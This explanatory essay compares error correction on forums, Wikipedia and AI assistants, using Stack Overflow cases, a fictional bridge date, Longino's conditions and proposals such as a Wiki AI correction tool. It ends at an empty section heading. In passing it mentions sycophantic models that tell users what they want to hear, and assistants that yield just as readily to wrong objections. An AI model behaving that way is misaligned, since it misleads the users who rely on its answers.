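# How forums, encyclopedias and language models correct their errors

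## What error correction means in a forum, an encyclopedia and a language model

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain, and any reader can change most of its articles. On an internet forum, people post questions or remarks and others reply underneath. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, is a much-studied example. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that uses a language model to answer questions in conversation. People go to all three for facts, and all three are sometimes wrong. A reader who spots an error on Wikipedia or a forum can post an objection where later readers will see it, but an assistant usually answers one person in private.

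Error correction means noticing, marking and repairing a false statement after somebody has published it or an assistant has given it as an answer. It differs from accuracy, which concerns how many statements are wrong at a given time. The best-known test of Wikipedia measured accuracy. In 2005 the journal *Nature* compared Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2009) later re-examined the raw data. Wikipedia averaged 3.9 errors per article and Britannica 3.0. Wikipedia was also more uneven, with more error-free entries and two that were worse than Britannica's worst. The comparison covered the articles only as they stood when the reviewers read them, so it didn't measure whether anyone later fixed the mistakes.

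In 2005, the legal scholar Richard Posner defended blogs by claiming that the blogosphere "has a better error-correction machinery than the conventional media do." Alvin Goldman, a philosopher of knowledge, quotes this in *The Social Epistemology of Blogging* (2008). Posner could be right even if the average blog post is less accurate than the average newspaper story. Whether quick correction makes up for careless publishing depends on how many errors are published and how quickly they are corrected.

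### How many errors stand at once

Standing errors are the false statements present in a source at a given moment. Repair time is the time between a false statement appearing and its removal or correction. Over the long run, a short formula connects the two:

standing errors = rate at which errors enter × mean repair time

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, relates the average number of things in a system to how often they arrive and how long they stay. If 20 customers an hour walk into a bank and stay six minutes (a tenth of an hour) on average, the bank has two customers in it on average. This holds even if customers arrive in clumps or some stay much longer than others, as long as the averages are the same and the bank isn't gradually filling up. In the same way, the average number of errors in an article is the rate at which errors are added multiplied by the average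 time each one remains.

A hypothetical article gains 0.5 errors a year. Editors fix half of them within a day and the other half after three years. The quick half adds at most 0.25 × 1/365, or about 0.0007, uncorrected errors at any moment, on average. The slow half adds 0.25 × 3, or 0.75. The article therefore contains about 0.75 errors on average, and the slow half accounts for 99.9% of them.

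A short median repair time can therefore be very misleading. The median is the time within which editors fix half the errors. Suppose they catch 51% of the errors within a day instead of 50%. The median repair time is then a day or less, but the article still contains about 0.74 errors on average. Speeding up the quick repairs from a day to a minute would barely change that average, whereas cutting the slow ones from three years to two would reduce it by a third. A reader who finds an error in this article has almost certainly found one that takes three years to fix, and it will remain for another year and a half on average.

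The formula assumes that every error is eventually removed. If some are never repaired, the number of errors keeps growing. A correct statement can also become an error. For example, a sentence that calls a building the tallest in the city becomes wrong when someone builds a taller one.

By this formula, the average of 3.9 errors per article in the *Nature* comparison is compatible with very different encyclopedias. An article could gain 39 errors a year and have each one removed in about five weeks, or gain one error every two and a half years and keep it for ten. Posner's bloggers could likewise publish three times as many errors as a newspaper, fix them in a tenth of the time, and have fewer uncorrected at any given moment. That might be little comfort to their readers, because the formula doesn't account for how many people see each error, and most people read a news item on the first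 day, before anyone has corrected it.

### Four steps, and one false claim

Repair time is a single number, but several things have to happen before the clock stops, and one more ought to happen afterwards:

1. Someone notices that the statement is false.
2. The doubt becomes visible to other readers.
3. Someone repairs the text.
4. The repair reaches the people who read or copied the error.

To see what each feature does, suppose the fictional Kelder Bridge opened in 1913, but somebody swaps two digits and writes 1931. A casual reader would have no reason to suspect the mistake.

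### The claim in a forum

On a question-and-answer forum, someone posts the claim in reply to a person who asked when the bridge opened. Another user can post a competing reply with the right year. Readers can vote on both replies, the person who asked can mark one as the accepted answer, and anyone can comment on it.

*RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2025) describes how votes, reputation, comments and edits work together on Stack Overflow. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Good contributions earn their authors reputation points, a rough measure of how far the community trusts them. Readers can upvote a comment but can't downvote it, and comments don't affect anyone's reputation, so users can post an objection without putting their reputation at risk. Only an answer's author and users with more than 2,000 reputation points can edit it directly. Other registered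 users can suggest an edit, which then has to pass a review. The site keeps every version and records who made each change and when.

A forum has many ways to show that an answer is in doubt, and somewhat fewer ways to act on that doubt. Shanto and colleagues describe a Stack Overflow answer from January 2011 that relied on Python's compiler module. Newer versions of Python deprecated the module, and in December 2018 a commenter pointed this out and named the replacement, but the answer didn't change until September 2022. For more than three and a half years, the correction was in the comments below the answer, which Stack Overflow partly hides by default.

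The accepted-answer mark can make things worse. It records the judgement, around the time of the question, of someone who didn't know the answer and had to ask. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019) found that 44.1% of the outdated answers it examined were accepted ones. A reader who has already copied the date "1931" from an answer into a school essay won't be told if that answer is later corrected.

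### The claim on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, a wrong year goes straight into the article, where it looks like the rest of the text and has no rival answer beside it. The article does have a public edit history, which records every version of the page and who changed what and when.

Registered editors can keep a watchlist, which shows them recent changes to pages they choose. *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019) also describes patrollers, volunteers who look through recent changes and new pages with help from anti-vandalism bots and software that scores the quality of each revision. At that time the work was still mostly manual. Swapped digits in a date are hard to catch this way, because the change looks like any other small edit unless someone knows the right date or checks it. On a few controversial or often-vandalised articles, edits by newcomers are reviewed before they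 appear, which reduces new errors but does not correct existing ones.

An editor who is sure of the mistake can revert it, which means restoring an earlier version of the page. Wikipedia's help page describes two ways to revert. The "undo" link removes an edit the editor selects from the page history. Rollback, which only administrators and approved editors have, reverts all of the last contributor's most recent consecutive edits at once, without a confirmation page.

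An editor who only suspects a mistake can add a "citation needed" tag to the sentence instead of changing the claim, so that every reader of the article sees the doubt. For a longer discussion, the editor can use the talk page, a public page where editors argue over the article. *Wikinformetrics* (2022) likens talk pages to open peer review, in which anyone can read the reviewers' comments. The comparison is only partly fair, because a journal finds reviewers before it publishes a paper, while an encyclopedia article on an obscure subject may never attract one.

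A failure in the fourth step can undo the third. In 2009 a Wikipedia editor entered 1991 as the release year of the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, and a BBC article repeated the date in 2011. People who contacted primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but Wikipedia's rules favour published secondary sources, and the BBC usually counts as a good one. Its article therefore became evidence for the date it had copied. Editors restored 1989 only after an American television station ran a story in 2019 about the mix-up, which they could cite.

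### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could reasonably continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model's guesses are more or less random at the start of training, which adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the guesses are good.

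A language model has no single entry reading "Kelder Bridge, 1931" that someone could correct. The tendency to produce "1931" is spread over weights that also affect many other outputs. OpenAI says the weights don't contain copies of the training text, which is slightly oversimplified because models can recite some much-repeated passages word for word.

The software chooses among likely tokens partly by chance, which is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose the model gives "1913" a probability of 0.7 and "1931" 0.3. Ten people who ask about the bridge will get, on average, seven right answers and three wrong ones, and none of them will see the answers the others got. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely one, so in theory the same question should always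 get the same answer.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A server handles many people's requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

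These variations matter most when the choice of next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several models and chips and found significant effects for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly any near 0 or 1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how rounding differences in the first few tokens can grow, changing the rest of a model's step-by-step reasoning and sometimes its final answer.

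Answers can vary without being wrong. Queens is in New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace were true. Variation can still be a useful warning sign. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) describes multiple sampling, which means giving a model the same problem several times and comparing or combining the results. This can substantially improve accuracy. Someone who asked about the bridge five times would probably see both dates and check. But a model that gives "1931" a probability of 0.99 will repeat it almost every time, and the agreement will look like confirmation even if the date is wrong.

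### The claim in an assistant

If an assistant gives the year as 1931 instead of 1913, the person most likely to notice is the user, who presumably asked because they didn't know the year. If the user does object, the assistant may well apologise and change its answer to 1913. This corrects the error in that conversation but doesn't change the model's weights, so the next person to ask is just as likely to get 1931.

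Many assistants also have a feedback button, typically a thumbs-down, that sends a complaint to the company but doesn't show it to other users.

In retrieval, an assistant searches for documents when a user asks a question and uses them in its answer. If the search finds a Wikipedia article that someone has already corrected, the assistant can give the right year even though its weights favor a wrong one. But the search may instead find an uncorrected copy. The assistant can also make mistakes when the documents are good. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns that ChatGPT can misunderstand a source, misquote it, or mix details from different places, even when it provides the source.

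That leaves retraining, in which the company adjusts the weights or builds a new model. OpenAI lists information from its users as one of the three main sources for developing its models, so a complaint about the bridge could in principle help correct the date for everyone, but a user can't tell whether it did. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may also release a new version under the same model name without announcing it. The wrong year might disappear, or a new one might appear, with no public edit history to show the change.

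For an assistant, the nearest equivalent to a count of standing errors is therefore the number of questions that the current model tends to get wrong. Each of these can do a lot of damage out of public view. If the model has a 0.3 probability of answering the question about the bridge wrongly, 10,000 people asking it would receive about 3,000 separate false answers.

| Step | Forum | Wikipedia | Assistant |
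|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Any reader; authors of rival replies | Any reader; watchlists, patrollers, bots | Mostly the user who asked |
| Doubt becomes visible | Comments, votes, competing replies | "Citation needed" tags, talk page | Only inside the conversation; feedback goes to the company |
| Someone repairs the text | Edit by the author or a trusted user | Edit or revert by almost anyone | New reply for one user; retraining for all |
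| Repair reaches those who saw the error | Only if they come back | Only if they come back; copies elsewhere remain | Only if they ask again after a fix |

All three systems are weak on the last row, since none of them finds the people it has misinformed. A returning reader is still better off on Wikipedia than with an assistant. If a reader remembers 1931 and now finds 1913, the edit history shows when the date changed and which editor changed it. A person who gets two different years from an assistant has no such history to check, and can't tell whether the company fixed an error or random sampling produced a different answer.

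## Three views of what readers lose by asking an assistant

Someone who asks an assistant a question sees no edit history, no comments under the answer and usually no rival answer beside it. How much that matters depends on how useful those features were. Some writers believe public dispute is the main reason Wikipedia deserves trust. Others think crowds of volunteers are poor at correcting errors and that there are better ways to correct a model. A few want to build Wikipedia's tools into assistants.

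### Reliability through public argument

Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of digital media, defends public dispute in Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025). Any reader can follow Wikipedia editors' disagreements in the edit histories and talk pages, and Zuckerman calls these disagreements "the magic that enables Wikipedia's reliability." If an editor writes a one-sided sentence, somebody from another side will probably object, and the two have to agree on wording. A sentence that has survived several such challenges deserves more trust than one that nobody has questioned.

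Zuckerman finds a similar virtue in the French *Encyclopédie*, which Denis Diderot and about 150 named contributors published from 1751. Mainstream theologians wrote for it alongside critics of the Church. Language models also learn from many people, but Zuckerman fears that they erase the individuals and leave "one opaque voice". A reader who knows that a theologian wrote the entry on miracles can allow for the author's leanings, which is much harder to do when a text blends many authors.

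In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, puts more weight on Wikipedia's rules. DiResta points out that anyone can read the written rules, so in principle a newcomer with a good source can win an argument against an editor with 20 years' experience. Editors also label thin sourcing and disputed neutrality, so readers can see where an article is weak. On Wikipedia, DiResta can object to an error on a talk page, show human editors the counter-evidence and appeal if they disagree. After reporting errors to Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, DiResta couldn't tell whether the reports had any effect on the bot. DiResta admits that Wikipedia's approach is slow.

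Wikipedia's editors have also changed the rules when the old ones worked badly. In a 2023 blog post, *It took me years to write it*, Magnus describes a talk in which the computer scientist Jim Hendler compared the alarm over ChatGPT with the earlier alarm over Wikipedia. People did get used to Wikipedia to some extent, but Hendler noted that its culture and practices also changed to address at least some of the complaints. Magnus adds that ChatGPT doesn't have a culture and practices in the same way.

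In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus describes five ways people decide whether to believe something they read online. They ask whether the source has authority, whether it sounds like an expert and whether the claim is plausible. They can also test the source on things they already know, or compare it with other sources. Magnus argues that chatbots make all five methods less reliable to some degree. A model can write in the style of a bridge engineer whether or not its facts about the bridge are right, and a good answer on one topic is weak evidence that its answer on the next will be good.

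Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, and the complaint that a chatbot can't consult a source no longer applies to assistants with retrieval. Magnus also thinks that asking the same chatbot several times is little better than asking it once. That seems too pessimistic, since getting two different dates for the same bridge is a good reason to check. The point about style has held up better, because an assistant's wrong answers are about as well written as its right ones, so readers don't get the warning that clumsy writing sometimes gives them in a forum post.

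Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that generative AI is an "unsafe" source and that trusting it is therefore not a route to knowledge. Philosophers usually call a belief safe if it couldn't easily have been false. In the earlier Kelder Bridge example, seven people in ten got the right year from the assistant, but any of them could easily have got the wrong one. This argument gets harder to make as models improve, because if 9,999 people in 10,000 got the right year, it would be odd to say they didn't know it.

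Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, has an argument that gets stronger as models improve. It starts from two ways in which a belief can be justified:

- On the reliabilist account, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works.
- On the reflective account, which Hila favours as the higher standard, the believer must also have access to the reasons and be able to judge them.

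Nobody can meet the reflective standard for everything. An engineer can use Pythagoras' theorem without remembering a proof, because other people have verified it. Hila calls this shared work "collective justification". It lets most people rely on others most of the time, as long as somebody in each field still examines the reasons.

Hila accepts that language models increasingly meet the reliabilist standard. The danger is that people will have less reason to understand anything for themselves if they can get correct results without effort. A profession could then become more accurate while fewer of its members could tell when the assistant was wrong. Public argument works against this, because an editor who wants to win a talk-page dispute has to give reasons that others can examine.

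### Longino's four conditions

Public argument can also be useless, as anyone who has read the comments under a news video will know. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, has tried to say what makes criticism useful. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), starts from the fact that data alone never settle which theory is right. Scientists need background assumptions to connect the two, for example to get from a correlation to a cause. People rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares, so they need critics who don't share them. Longino sets four conditions for a community in which such criticism can turn individual opinion into something closer to knowledge:

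1. Venues. There are publicly recognised forums where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Uptake. The community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs change over time in response to the criticism.
3. Shared standards. Critics can appeal to public standards, which makes their criticism relevant to the community's aims. People can criticise the standards too.
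4. Equality of intellectual authority. Agreement comes from a discussion that includes all relevant perspectives, and power doesn't decide it.

Longino's later book, *The Fate of Knowledge*, calls the last condition "tempered" equality, and Rolin (2021) uses the same wording. Longino never meant it to give a crank the same say as a specialist on every question. She wrote the conditions for scientific communities, but they fit the three systems here reasonably well.

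| Condition | Forum | Wikipedia | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | Comments and competing replies below the question | Talk pages and edit summaries | Private conversation; papers and news reports elsewhere |
| Uptake | The author or a trusted user may edit the answer, sometimes years later | Almost anyone may edit; others may revert | A new reply for one user; the company may or may not change the model |
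| Shared standards | Site rules, plus votes that need no stated reason | Written policies on sources and neutrality | The company's own, with many details secret |
| Tempered equality | Reputation points determine who can edit directly | Open to almost everyone, with extra powers for administrators | Users can complain, but the company decides |

In principle, Wikipedia comes closest to meeting all four. A forum downvote is an awkward case because it registers an objection without giving the author anything to answer. An assistant that changes its answer when the user objects is merely agreeing with the user if it would give way just as readily to a wrong objection, even though it seems to show perfect uptake.

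It might be fairer to judge a company together with its users and outside critics, since an assistant on its own isn't a community. People criticise models in public and companies respond, but outsiders can't see what the companies changed. Magnus observes that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly denounced, it may have improved generally, or its makers may have blocked only that answer.

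Wikipedia is weakest on Longino's fourth condition, that a consensus must not come from "the exercise of political or economic power, or of the exclusion of dissenting perspectives". Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left in 2002, thinks much of its consensus comes from such power or exclusion.

### The case against the crowd

In *End decision-making by “consensus”*, Sanger says that “consensus” originally meant agreement on a text that described every side fairly. Editors who disagreed about the facts could still agree on how to describe their disagreement. Now, he says, the community selects one view, or a few leading views, and calls the result a consensus. In his account, the side with the most senior editors and administrators wins. If that's right, a visible talk page is less of a safeguard than Zuckerman supposes, because most readers see only the article, where the losing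 side may not appear.

Elsewhere in the same series of essays, Sanger describes Wikipedia's government as "an unfair and anonymous oligarchy" and calls for an elected editorial legislature. Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* gives this description a little support. It counts 822 administrators on the site and only 16 "bureaucrats", who can appoint new administrators. But having few officials doesn't by itself show that they abuse their position. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, told Reason that the most powerful editors aren't egregiously breaking the rules.

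Reason also tells the story of Betty Wills, who began editing in 2011 with an article about a fish, the alligator gar, and once won an "Editor of the Week" award. Wills later got into disputes over articles about Donald Trump, including one over whether to change the title "Racial Views of Donald Trump" to "Accusations of Racism against Donald Trump". An editor known as Mr. X rejected the change and a few weeks later brought an arbitration case against Wills, which ended in a ban from the Trump article. Wills says Mr. X had written one of the rules in the case and altered it to fit. This account gives only one side, because Mr. X's identity is secret and Reason could not reach the editor, who has since disappeared from the site.

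A reader commenting on Sanger's essay complains that poor material can stay in an article for years without anyone looking at it closely, but as soon as somebody tries to replace it with something better, other editors apply the strictest reading of the rules to the new text. If so, the worst articles would be among the hardest to fix. This is one person's impression, but errors could plausibly last this way.

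Most of these quarrels are about emphasis and framing. Someone who wants to correct the opening date of a bridge is unlikely to end up in arbitration. But the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had trouble correcting a simple fact. In *Digital Maoism*, Lanier (2006) complained that his Wikipedia entry described him as a film director because he had once made a short experimental film. Whenever someone corrected the entry, somebody else restored the error within a day, and two reporters then asked Lanier about his film career. The most persistent editors were prevailing over the person who knew most about the subject.

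More broadly, Lanier objected to the belief that a wiki's problems will gradually be fixed if people keep editing. He wrote that sometimes they are and sometimes they aren't, and that "often we don't live long enough to find out." Wales replied that he didn't hold this belief, that he knew of no prominent Wikipedian who did, and that individuals write the articles using their own judgment. Lanier also thought *Nature*'s comparison of Wikipedia with Britannica had favored Wikipedia, because it used scientific topics that cause little controversy and that plenty of graduate students can write about.

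Lanier did think crowds could be clever in the right circumstances. When students guess the number of jellybeans in a jar, their average guess is often very close. He suggested that a collective is more likely to be smart under three conditions: it doesn't set its own questions, its answers can be judged by a simple result, and individuals control the quality of the information it receives. These conditions nearly hold when a crowd establishes the date of a bridge, but not when it tries to summarize a presidency fairly.

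Neither Sanger nor Lanier would hand the job to AI. Sanger told Reason that people shouldn't leave it to a machine to summarise what they think they know. Lanier complained in 2006 that people lower their own standards to make computers look intelligent. Both argue against relying on crowds, but neither gives a reason to rely on assistants instead.

### One repair for everyone, and checks without a crowd

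Part of that argument is about scale. If 50 websites have copied a wrong date from Wikipedia, correcting the article leaves 50 wrong copies. A company that corrects a model changes the answer for everyone who asks from then on. If retraining cut the chance of a wrong year for the Kelder Bridge from 30% to 1%, the next 10,000 people to ask would get about 100 wrong answers instead of 3,000. They wouldn't need to know that anyone had complained, and a stranger couldn't change the date back overnight.

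The same reach makes a bad change more dangerous, because if the company makes the model worse, everyone gets the worse version. The company also has to find out about the error, and a crowd of volunteers is one way of finding errors. For some kinds of question, however, a computer can do the checking.

The most striking example so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

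Nobody had to do that, because the proof was in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Someone first states the theorem in Lean, with a precise definition of every term. The proof is a series of steps in the same language. A comparatively small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. It accepts the proof only if every step passes. The kernel applies the same rules whether a famous mathematician, a student or an AI wrote the line.

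The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as correct the day after the release, following several independent checks. An error on Wikipedia can last because nobody who would recognise it reads the sentence, whereas a computer checked every line of this proof. People still had to make sure that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody had slipped in an extra axiom, but that is far less work than checking 17 million lines.

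Hila would probably be less impressed, because the certificate gives people an excellent reason to believe that the theorem is true but no idea why. In Hila's terms, someone who accepts the theorem because of the check has reliable information but lacks reflective knowledge. A shorter version followed on 25 November, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein that confirmed it too. This version has 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which should help anyone who wants to understand the argument.

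Zuckerman and DiResta could also cite the episode in support of their view. The proof and the rules for judging it were public, and people outside Anthropic could run the check themselves. The episode involved no argument because there was very little left to argue about.

A program can settle few questions on its own. It can check a calculation, run tests on code or check whether a quotation appears in the document an assistant cites. For other questions, such as when the Kelder Bridge opened, the answer depends on records that may be wrong, so somebody has to decide which sources to believe. Wikipedia's editors spend much of their time arguing about this.

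### Assistants as a channel for experts

The philosopher Dan Williams makes a broader case for assistants in the essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). Williams argues that social media shifted power from experts to the masses, but that language models are "a technocratising force" that gives influence back to expert opinion. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the passage at more length. According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*, Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who calls language models an "epistemically converging" technology, meaning that they bring people's views of reality closer together.

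Williams also compares chatbots with a proposal by Walter Lippmann, an American journalist writing about a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too large for citizens to understand from their own experience. He wanted "intelligence bureaus" that would use scientific methods to assemble the facts and explain them to the public, as Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* recounts. Williams thinks AI companies have now built something like this while pursuing profit.

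Another version of the argument compares AI with older media. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* quotes an article that groups the printing press with TikTok, because both let many more people publish and so amplified radical voices. The article groups chatbots with radio and television, which were left to elites and experts because they were expensive to enter.

This view defends what goes into the answers more than how anyone corrects them. By the earlier formula, a source that corrects errors slowly can still have few standing errors if few enter. If assistants mostly repeat what experts believe, and experts are mostly right, users may lose little by not having a talk page. But on a question where the experts are wrong, everyone would get the same wrong answer, and an outsider with better evidence would have no obvious place to submit it.

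Other writers fear much the same convergence that Williams welcomes. KMWorld's *The ChatGPT ways of knowledge* complains that chatbots give the majority's view and hide the fact that knowing is "a contentious human practice". Williams has the stronger case on the shape of the Earth, but on a question that historians still dispute, a summary that gave only the majority view would mislead people even if every sentence in it were true. Assistants also may not bring people together. Eric Levitz of Vox, in *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence*, is sympathetic to Williams and Matthews but acknowledges that sycophantic models, which tell users what they want to hear, could reinforce the delusions of ideologues.

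### A wiki inside the assistant

Despite its complaint, KMWorld concedes that engineers could build chatbots that present more of what the world thinks. In a post called *Wiki AI*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski sketches how they might do this. Demski proposes Wikipedia as the example language models should follow, and credits the idea to the researcher Tom Everitt. Demski worries that language models could instead work like social media, spreading misinformation and keeping users hooked.

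Demski agrees with Magnus that something is missing. For Demski, language models lack "a good story for why it might become increasingly trustworthy over time." Wikipedia has one, since anyone who notices a problem can correct it, and other editors can filter out malicious changes. The claim is about change over time, so it could be true even if today's assistants were more accurate than today's Wikipedia. It may be a little unfair to the companies, which do have a story about training and testing new models, though users have to take most of it on trust.

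Demski's main proposal is a correction tool. When an assistant gets something wrong, the user highlights it and opens a "corrections wizard", which goes through several steps:

1. The user types a correction, or explains what is wrong and lets the assistant suggest corrections, to check that it has understood.
2. The user changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, so that it will do better next time. The assistant can help with this too. The new instruction can also go into a separate file that the assistant fetches only when it is relevant.
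3. The tool tries the changed instructions on other situations to see whether they do any harm, and the user revises them until they work well.
4. If the instructions eventually become too long, the user can fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that the changes become part of its weights.

Suppose a user corrects the opening date of the Kelder Bridge from 1931 to 1913. An instruction to say "1913" would fix one fact, while an instruction to look for an official record before giving any bridge's opening date might fix hundreds. But the broader instruction might also make the assistant refuse to date a medieval bridge that has no such record. The third step is meant to catch such side effects. It matters less on Wikipedia, where changing a date in one article doesn't normally change anything in another.

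On its own, the tool would mostly help the person who used it. A correction would last beyond one conversation, but the next stranger to ask about the bridge would still be told 1931. To help strangers as well, people would have to share their corrections, and someone would have to decide which ones to accept. Demski suggests that a collective version might need to adapt Wikipedia's methods of government, in which case Sanger's complaints about them could easily apply to it too. Demski also suggests, more modestly, that since wikis existed before Wikipedia, perhaps someone has to invent the Wiki AI first and work out the "-pedia" later.

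Demski also suggests that, instead of giving a single answer, the assistant could show what percentages and types of people might answer in particular ways. This is possible in principle because a base model, which is a language model before the extra training that turns it into an assistant, is a very good statistical model of human writing. Demski would trust such statistics more than an answer that a company has tuned for "truth" in private.

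This would be a dissent display, which shows the user competing answers, conflicting sources or objections beside an answer. It might show that most engineers would say 1913 while most travel writers would say 1931. That would at least warn the user that there is something to check. But these figures would be a model's predictions about what people write, not a survey of what they believe. They also wouldn't settle who was right, because if nearly everyone had copied the wrong date, the display would show nearly everyone agreeing on it.

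Demski also imagines scholars putting personal models on their websites, tuned to represent their own ideas. Visitors could question the model or try to talk it out of a mistake. The owner would read the conversations and might be persuaded, and then both the owner's position and the model's would change. If a visitor had talked the model into something silly, the owner would correct only the model. Visitors could choose between a "stable" version, in which the owner had approved every revision, and an "unstable" one with automatic revisions. This arrangement meets Longino's second condition well, because a named person takes responsibility for responding to criticism. It meets the first less well, unless the owner publishes the conversations so that later visitors can see the objections.

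In *Virtual Comments*, the writer Gwern proposes that a model could imitate various users of the forum LessWrong and write the comments they might make on an author's draft. The software would save its calculations after reading a long text and reuse them for each request. The comments could help an author deal with obvious objections before publishing. But a dozen critics imitated by one model may all have the same blind spots, and Longino wanted critics because they don't share one another's assumptions.

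The social network X already combines people and AI in its Community Notes system. Users propose notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate them. A note appears only when contributors with different perspectives agree on it. DiResta, despite her doubts about AI encyclopedias, reports that language models now write some of these notes and do it well, in neutral language that people appreciate. People still judge the notes that models write. Sanger also likes the system and suggests that Wikipedia could weight its editors' votes in a similar way.

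Demski admits that parts of the plan are fantasy. Demski would like assistants to cite the training data behind an answer, for example, but concedes that this may be too hard. Magnus raises the more practical difficulty that AI companies may have no interest in such changes. Users may prefer an assistant that just answers to one that shows them a page of disagreement, which takes longer to read.

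### The facts in dispute

These writers partly want different things. Hila values understanding for its own sake, and no measurement will talk Lanier out of his dislike of anonymous prose. But a good deal of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

- How quickly and how fully do Wikipedia's editors repair false statements? Zuckerman's argument needs them to find quiet errors as well as obvious vandalism. Lanier expects them to put some errors back.
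- When somebody replies to a wrong answer on a forum, does the answer change, or does the correction sit underneath it for years?
- Do votes favour correct answers? Voters may be herding, which means following the votes already visible instead of their own judgment.
- If a company repairs a model, does the error disappear however people phrase the question, and does the repair create new errors elsewhere?
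- Do readers notice when an answer is wrong? Both the talk page and Demski's correction tool are useless until somebody does.
- Does showing doubt or disagreement help people reject false answers, or does it make them doubt true ones as well?
- Will enough people go on correcting things in public? Ralph Hertwig and other researchers warn, in the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, that these models could weaken people's motivation to contribute to collective knowledge. An assistant that looks up the Kelder Bridge on Wikipedia still needs someone to have corrected the date there.

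## How quickly and how fully Wikipedia repairs false claims

The earliest tests of Wikipedia only counted the errors in a set of articles on a given day. Later researchers measured repair by planting false claims and waiting for corrections, or by tracing real errors through the public edit history.

### Accuracy on a given day

In 2005, *Nature* compared 42 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles on scientific subjects. Reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts.

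Britannica called *Nature*'s study "fatally flawed". It said the journal had shown reviewers only excerpts of some articles and had pieced others together, partly from Britannica's youth edition. It also said *Nature* hadn't checked whether the reviewers were right, and that many of the supposed errors were differences of editorial opinion. Britannica thought it odd to say Wikipedia "comes close" when Wikipedia had a third more errors. *Nature* admitted combining some texts but stood by the result. It replied that any mistakes by its reviewers didn't favor either encyclopedia, and that it had sometimes used excerpts from both.

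That answer addresses bias but not chance. *Nature* gave no margin of error, and a few bad articles can move the average in a sample of only 42. Britannica also said its errors were mostly omissions, while Wikipedia's were more often false statements. If so, Wikipedia had more to correct than the totals suggest, since an omission leaves nothing false on the page. However, the German computing magazine *c't* closely checked 56 topics in four digital encyclopedias in 2007 and found no more errors in the German Wikipedia than in its commercial competitors.

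If two Wikipedia articles contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. A more recent study, *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), tested 700 facts drawn at random from the English edition as of 1 November 2024. An AI system searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions and flagged 44 of the facts. People checked these and confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The researchers estimate with 99% confidence that between 1.6% and 5.0% of facts in the whole encyclopedia are contradicted elsewhere in it, which would be between 38 million and 122 million facts.

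The 3.3% figure counts contradictions between articles, so it only approximates the error rate. The sampled fact may be the true one of the pair, which makes the figure too high. But the search will have missed some contradictions, and it can't find a false statement if no other article covers the same fact. A wrong opening date for the Kelder Bridge would count only if another article gave the right one. The true share of false statements could easily be higher than 3.3%, but this study isn't enough to tell how much higher.

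Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 contradictions from a list of about 50,000 important articles that volunteers actively maintain. More than half were numerical discrepancies, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. Small numerical errors therefore survive even in maintained articles, probably in part because a reader who sees 1914 instead of 1913 has no reason to suspect a mistake.

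### Errors planted on purpose

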